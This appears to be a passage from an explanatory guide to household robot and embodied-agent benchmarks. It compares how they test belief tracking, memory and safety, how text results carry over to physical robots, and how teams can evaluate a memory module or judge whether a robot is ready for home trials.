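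Model A might keep its lead just because it is better overall. The researchers should also run one model with and without a change that affects only its beliefs, such as a more accurate belief store. A gain in both the symbolic and the real kitchens would support the reply. They should also have people label the causes of the real failures. A symbolic test would address a large part of the problem if outdated or missing beliefs caused 30% of those failures, but if they caused 2%, even a perfect measure of belief tracking would do little to predict whether the robot will put the dishes away.

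## Choosing between this test and other household evaluations

A symbolic kitchen with a hidden state is suited to the narrow question of whether an agent keeps track of facts it can't currently see and corrects its beliefs after a refused action. Evaluators often want to know something else, such as whether a robot can pick up a wet glass or will remember to turn off the stove. Household benchmarks exist for all of these questions, and at least one well-known benchmark hides nothing from the agent.

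### Tracking hidden facts

Text games are the closest alternatives. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) combines 122 games from five collections, including TextWorld, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. The agent gets a very short prompt and up to 100 steps per game, and scores between 0 and 100. The best average scores in early 2025 were 100 on TextWorld, 83.3 on ALFWorld and 13.4 on Jericho, a collection of games written for human players.

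A better memory could not raise the top TextWorld score. In Jericho, difficult puzzles and the step limit could hide the effect of better memory, since even a perfect walkthrough earns only 57% of the points in 100 steps. ALFWorld is the only collection without informative error messages, so an overall average mixes two kinds of feedback. It makes sense to report each collection separately.

*Plant in Cupboard, Orange on Table, Book on Shelf* (Jordan, Hakimov and Schlangen, February 2025) introduced AdventureGame, a text game from the University of Potsdam that comes closer to the test described here. Its simulator stores the house as a set of facts, and the agent has to deliver three objects without being given a list of valid commands. When an action fails, the agent gets a specific message, for example that it can't get to the hallway from its current room. The simulator also counts how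 many facts each action reveals to the agent for the first time, so a researcher can work out what the agent had the evidence to know.

The best of the 14 models, o3-mini, completed 73.4% of 128 episodes. Another 14.1% ended early, mostly because the model left out the required ">" before its command. These formatting errors have nothing to do with memory, so a team using this game should correct them automatically. Better models tended to stop exploring once they had found something similar to the target, such as a side table when the task required a table.

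*VirtualHome* and BEHAVIOR tasks also exist in a symbolic form with no hidden state. *Embodied Agent Interface* (2024) gives a language model the starting state and one of four jobs: turn an instruction into a formal goal, divide a goal into subgoals, write a sequence of actions, or write an action's preconditions and effects. A checker then sorts errors in the plans into missing steps (such as taking milk from a closed fridge without opening it first), extra steps, steps in the wrong order, objects that don't exist, and actions that an object doesn't allow.

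*NeurIPS 2025 Foundation Models Meet Embodied Agents Challenge* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on these four jobs. The best commercial model in the preliminary tests, o1-preview from 2024, averaged 74.9% on BEHAVIOR. The winning team, which trained its models on answers corrected with the help of the organisers' checker, averaged 98.5% on BEHAVIOR and 81.7% on VirtualHome. Gemini 2.5 Pro, without such training, averaged 73.4% and 61.2%. This kind of test can quickly show whether a model knows that it must open a closed fridge before taking something out, but not whether it remembers which fridge is closed.

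### Seeing, moving and grasping

ALFRED, the 3D benchmark that ALFWorld is based on, is a better choice if the agent has to work from images. Its agent sees the room through a camera and uses small commands such as moving ahead, turning and picking up. ALFRED also includes step-by-step instructions written by people, such as walking over to the microwave. Shridhar and colleagues left these out of ALFWorld so that the agent would have to work out the steps from the goal alone.

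ALFRED also reports a condition score. If the task is to put a hot potato on the countertop, the three conditions are that something is hot, that a potato is on the countertop, and that a hot potato is on the countertop. An agent that delivers a cold potato scores one third. The score doesn't show whether the agent forgot to heat the potato or failed to recognise the microwave.

BEHAVIOR-1K is closer to a real house. It has 1,000 household activities in a simulator with liquids and soft objects, and the robot has to move its base, torso, arms and grippers. The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge uses 100 of these activities in seven scenes. The robot receives colour images, depth measurements and readings from its joints, but no written failure messages. Teams can train on 20,000 human demonstrations.

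The main measure is the Q-score, which the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* defines as the fraction of subgoals completed, using whichever version of the goal the robot came closest to meeting. Scores have risen quickly. The 2025 winner scored 0.260 on a private test. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) reported 0.615 for the second-placed system of 2026, which fully completed 41.2% of its runs. The task set had doubled from 50 to 100, so the scores are not directly comparable. The time limit fell from twice the average human time to 1.5 times, so extra time does not explain the rise. On the public test set, the system in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* scored 0.641 and fully completed 45.4% of its runs.

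BEHAVIOR requires some memory, because a kitchen can look the same at two different stages of a chore. In 2025, the Robot Learning Collective's *winning behavior 1k challenge* listed this as one of the main difficulties. To address it, the team gave its robot's controller camera frames from the past two seconds and an estimate of how far the task had progressed. The progress estimate is a kind of belief, but the benchmark doesn't score it. A robot can evidently complete many of these chores without an explicit record of where everything is, so a high Q-score is weak evidence of good belief tracking.

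*EmbodiedBench* (2025) is useful for comparing models across different kinds of work. It reports results for 19 models that accept images, on 1,128 tasks in four environments that range from household planning to navigation and handling objects. Its six subsets cover abilities such as common sense, spatial awareness and long-term planning. A weak result on the visual subset and a strong one on planning would suggest examining how the model uses visual information, but neither subset isolates the agent's beliefs. AsgardBench is a more focused test of whether an agent can revise a plan from images, since it leaves out navigation.

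The LongAct benchmark in *When Robots Do the Chores* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) falls between these approaches. The agent gets images, depth and correct outlines of every object, and a library of skills carries out its decisions. Each of the 300 tasks combines about nine goals, such as preparing a desk with a laptop, a cup of coffee and a lamp. Agents often take more than 2,000 steps.

### Working with people and remembering over days

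PARTNR tests collaboration on household tasks, such as moving objects together. *WorldLines* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) classifies it as a benchmark with physical actions but no lasting world state between tasks. PARTNR is therefore the natural choice for testing how agents divide work, but a poor one for testing whether a robot remembers earlier tasks. Working with a partner also makes an agent's beliefs outdated when the partner moves something out of its sight. An evaluator who wants to study this should log what each partner saw, so that agents aren't penalized for missing changes they couldn't observe.

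WorldLines tests an agent's memory over several days. It generates a household history of conversations, actions and device changes, then gives the agent 310 questions and 21 planning tasks. In one example, Bob's weekend coffee timer is set to 08:30. Two days later he sets it to 04:00 by mistake, and the robot corrects it to 07:00. An agent using a memory system called Mem0 was asked what time Bob had set by mistake, and it answered 08:30 instead of 04:00.

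Zhang and colleagues' own system, ObsMem, keeps separate records of events, current states, beliefs and commitments. It marks a belief as fresh if the robot observed the fact directly and nothing relevant has happened since. A belief becomes stale if a later event could have changed the fact, uncertain after several such events, and contradicted if there is conflicting evidence. If Bob reports that the laptop is on the sofa, the robot stores that with less confidence than if it had seen the laptop there.

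ObsMem answered 69% of the questions perfectly, compared with 53% for the best existing systems. One of these, A-mem, found a relevant part of the history for 84% of questions but retrieved only 36% of the specific events needed, so remembering roughly when something happened was evidently not enough. There is much less evidence that the belief records help. Removing them lowered the average mark on questions about hidden changes from 0.28 to zero, but there were only six such questions.

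### Acting safely

*SPOC* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can finish household chores without creating hazards, such as leaving a tap running. It uses a 3D simulator where a one-armed robot can move only to objects it has already observed. The benchmark has five tasks each for fire, water, injury, damage and contamination. Some safety rules set a deadline, such as closing a tap within three steps, and others set a precondition, such as cleaning a bowl before putting an apple in it. A task counts as a success only if the agent completes every subgoal and breaks no safety rule.

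GPT-5 mini succeeded in 6 of 25 tasks (24%) when it had to search for objects, and in 9 (36%) when a special command took it straight to them. The command also removed much of the walking, so the difference does not isolate the effect of hiding objects.

These results came from prompts that contained the safety rules. When the prompts left the rules out, none of the ten models succeeded more than 1.3% of the time. Kim and colleagues conclude that models rarely consider safety on their own. That may be true, but no agent could guess some of the rules exactly. For example, an agent that sensibly turned off the tap on the fifth step would fail a rule that allowed only three steps. A fairer version would base deadlines on when damage occurs, such as when the sink overflows.

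SimuHome is a better fit for another safety problem, a scheduled command that fails without notifying the agent.

### The benchmarks compared

The table includes Ego2World for comparison. In October, Cheng and colleagues made condition scores Ego2World's main measure for distinguishing models, with strict success as a baseline.

| Benchmark | What it hides | Feedback during the task | Main score | Direct measure of belief? |
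|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego2World | Everything outside the local view | The failed precondition, sometimes with a repair | Condition score and strict success | No, but researchers can inspect the belief store |
| TALES | Mostly what is outside the current location | Error messages, except in ALFWorld | Game points | No |
| AdventureGame | Other rooms and the contents of closed containers | Specific failure messages | All goals met when the agent stops | No, but it logs what the agent has observed |
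| Embodied Agent Interface | Nothing | None | Accuracy on four jobs, with error types | No |
| ALFRED | Whatever is out of view | New images | Strict success and condition score | No |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | Whatever the sensors miss | New sensor readings | Q-score and strict success | No |
| EmbodiedBench | Whatever is out of view | New images | Results by ability | No |
| LongAct | Whatever is out of view | New images, depth and object outlines | Condition score and strict success | No |
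| SPOC | Objects the agent has not yet found | A message when an action breaks a physical rule | Success without a safety violation | No |
| WorldLines | Events the robot did not witness | None after the history ends | Marks for answers and plans | Yes, through questions |

The table omits PARTNR because it is useful for testing how an agent works with a partner rather than how it handles hidden information. Only WorldLines measures beliefs directly, but it doesn't have the agent act on them in an interactive house. An evaluator who wants to test both beliefs and actions has to add belief questions to one of the interactive tests.

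### Does success in text carry over?

ALFWorld provides the most direct evidence because each of its text games has a matching 3D scene. Shridhar and colleagues trained their agent, BUTLER, in text and then moved it to the 3D house without further training. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed across all task types.

| Setting | Familiar rooms | Unfamiliar rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 40 | 35 |
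| 3D, with perfect perception and movement | 37 | 26 |
| 3D, with BUTLER's own perception and movement | 19 | 10 |

In unfamiliar rooms, BUTLER's score fell 25 percentage points when it moved from text to 3D, and perfect perception and movement would have recovered 16 of them. The other nine probably reflect other differences between the two worlds, such as objects being too large for a container. The text scores may also be slightly inflated, because Shridhar and colleagues chose the best of eight trained agents by text score for each set of rooms. Some decline would therefore be likely even in a second set of text games.

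A high text score on one type of task didn't predict a high 3D score on the same type. Shridhar and colleagues trained a separate agent for each type and tested it in unfamiliar rooms. The agent trained to cool an object had the highest success rate in text, at 91%, but succeeded only 19% of the time in 3D. The agent trained to simply place an object had the highest success rate in 3D, at 24%, and succeeded in 50% of text games.

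Training in text helped agents in unfamiliar 3D rooms. With perfect perception and movement, agents trained only in text completed 34.3% of tasks there, compared with 23.1% for agents trained only in 3D. In familiar rooms, the agents trained in 3D did better, completing 33.6% against 27.1%. Shridhar and colleagues suggest that text let the agents learn the tasks without also having to deal with physical failures. This supports using text to teach planning, but it doesn't show that the best agent in a text test will also be the best at controlling a robot.

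The gap was still large in 2025. The winner of the symbolic competition wrote successful action sequences for 98% of its BEHAVIOR tasks, while the winner of the physical challenge had a Q-score of 0.26. Although the tasks were different and the symbolic models started with the full state of the house, writing down the right actions was clearly easier than carrying them out.

LongAct shows what remains difficult when the agent doesn't have to identify objects from raw images or control individual joints. In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues reported that GPT-5, with a harness for planning and memory, met 59.0% of the goal conditions and fully completed 16.0% of tasks. People controlling the robot with a keyboard and mouse met 92.9% and completed 66.7%. A language model sorted the failures into execution errors (46.3%), planning errors (27.7%) and errors of perception or memory (26.0%). If its labels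 are right, about three-quarters of the failures would remain even with perfect perception and memory. Only 10.7% of the failures involved something the agent had failed to recall.

Today's strongest general models can control robots directly, which narrows the gap between planning and acting. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) covers 12 simulated benchmarks and eight real robot set-ups. The model studied human demonstrations before most of the simulated tests and wrote itself notes and small programs. He et al. cite a run on the 2026 BEHAVIOR tasks in which the model completed 37 of 100, with one attempt at each. The 95% interval, about 28% to 47%, includes the 41.2% scored by their own specially trained system.

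The main problem on real robots was that the model couldn't keep trying, because hundreds of extra attempts would risk damage or take far too long. On RoboDojo, a simulated robot-handling test, allowing ten times as many steps roughly tripled its success. The study's prototype benchmark also keeps the world running while the model thinks, so an observation can be out of date by the time the robot moves. In these tests, the model sometimes lost track of the side effects of its actions, such as a fridge it had left open. A symbolic test could easily include the open fridge, but in most of those described here, the world doesn't change while the agent decides.

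Recovery can also depend more on movement than on belief, because a robot with an accurate belief about what went wrong still has to change how it moves. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* describes a real robot making pour-over coffee. After the robot failed at one filter-handling step, trying again worked in 14 of 100 trials. With an added component that used the history of the failed attempt to adjust the movement, it worked in 94.

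None of these studies improved only an agent's beliefs and then measured the effect in both text and a real home. Their results support using text tests to find planning and memory faults before involving a robot, but don't show how to convert a text score into a real-world success rate.

### A team testing a memory module

The 310 WorldLines questions are a good start for a team deciding whether to keep a module it has built to remember where household objects are. If the questions are independent and two systems have perfect-answer rates near 69% and 53%, the difference between them has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. This would give the test an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 11 points. The 21 planning tasks are far too few to detect a difference of that size. Marked as pass or fail, they would give a standard error of about 15 points, so the team should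 read those plans individually instead of relying on the average.

The next step is to run the same agent with and without the module in a simulator with a hidden state. The tasks should require the agent to use information from earlier in the episode, as when it must move the kettle to where it found the mug. The team should also switch off hints and repairs that could make up for a poor memory. Detecting a rise in success from 50% to 65% takes about 170 independent tasks per version, or fewer if the two versions tend to succeed on the same tasks. AdventureGame's 128 episodes are a reasonable pilot, and the team can use its log to count how often the agent searches for something it has already seen.

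| Answers to questions | Repeated searches | Completed tasks | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Fewer | More | Keep the module |
| Better | Fewer | No clear change | Keep it if searching is slow or expensive |
| Better | No clear change | No clear change | Check whether the stored facts reach the planner |
| No better | Any result | Any result | Fix the module before running more tasks |

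The outcome in the second row is realistic. When Zhu and colleagues removed the memory of past events from their LongAct agent, it met almost the same share of goal conditions (51.3% compared with 51.2%) but took 31% more navigation steps. The agent still had its separate map of object locations, so this result doesn't show that remembering locations is unimportant.

The team can skip ALFWorld as a main test, because a script with almost no memory can complete all the unfamiliar games. BEHAVIOR would also be a poor choice at this stage, because if the robot drops half the objects, only a very large improvement in memory would show in the score.

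### A team deciding whether a home robot is ready for trials

A second team has a robot that tidies kitchens and wants to test it in volunteers' homes. A good text score isn't enough to decide whether to go ahead, though a bad one may be a reason to wait. The team should first distinguish a supervised trial, where someone can stop the robot at once, from leaving the robot alone with a family. A robot that completes 45% of its chores may be worth studying under supervision, but it is not ready to work alone.

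The robot should start in a simulator such as BEHAVIOR, using the same cameras, software and time limits that it will have in the home. Speed matters as well as success. In the GPT-6 Astra run, preparation and execution together took more than 400 minutes per task on average, while the human demonstrations averaged just under six minutes. Preparation and execution also used more than 70 million tokens per task, or about $70 by the study's rule of thumb.

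Measuring safety takes many more runs than SPOC's 25 tasks. If the robot commits no violations in 25 independent runs, its true violation rate could still be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. With no violations in 300 runs, the upper limit is about 1%. At ten chores a day, a 1% rate would mean a violation every ten days on average. The runs should include hazards that the instructions don't mention, such as a tap left running, because people rarely remind a helper about them.

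The decisive test is to run the actual robot in a mock kitchen while people move things around it. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* used 20 trials for each of its 12 real tabletop tasks and reported an average success rate of 57.9%. Twenty trials leave a lot of uncertainty about any single task. A robot that succeeds in 18 of them has an estimated success rate of 90%, with a 95% interval from 70% to 97%. A team that requires 90% reliability on a particular task needs many more trials to confirm it.

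The hidden-state test is useful again when the robot makes mistakes. If it leaves the fridge open in six of 100 runs, for example, the team can recreate those six situations in text and check whether the agent believes the door is closed. If it does, the team should work on the agent's memory. If the agent knows the door is open and leaves anyway, the fault is in its planning. If the text agent closes the door every time, the team should look at the robot's cameras and grip.
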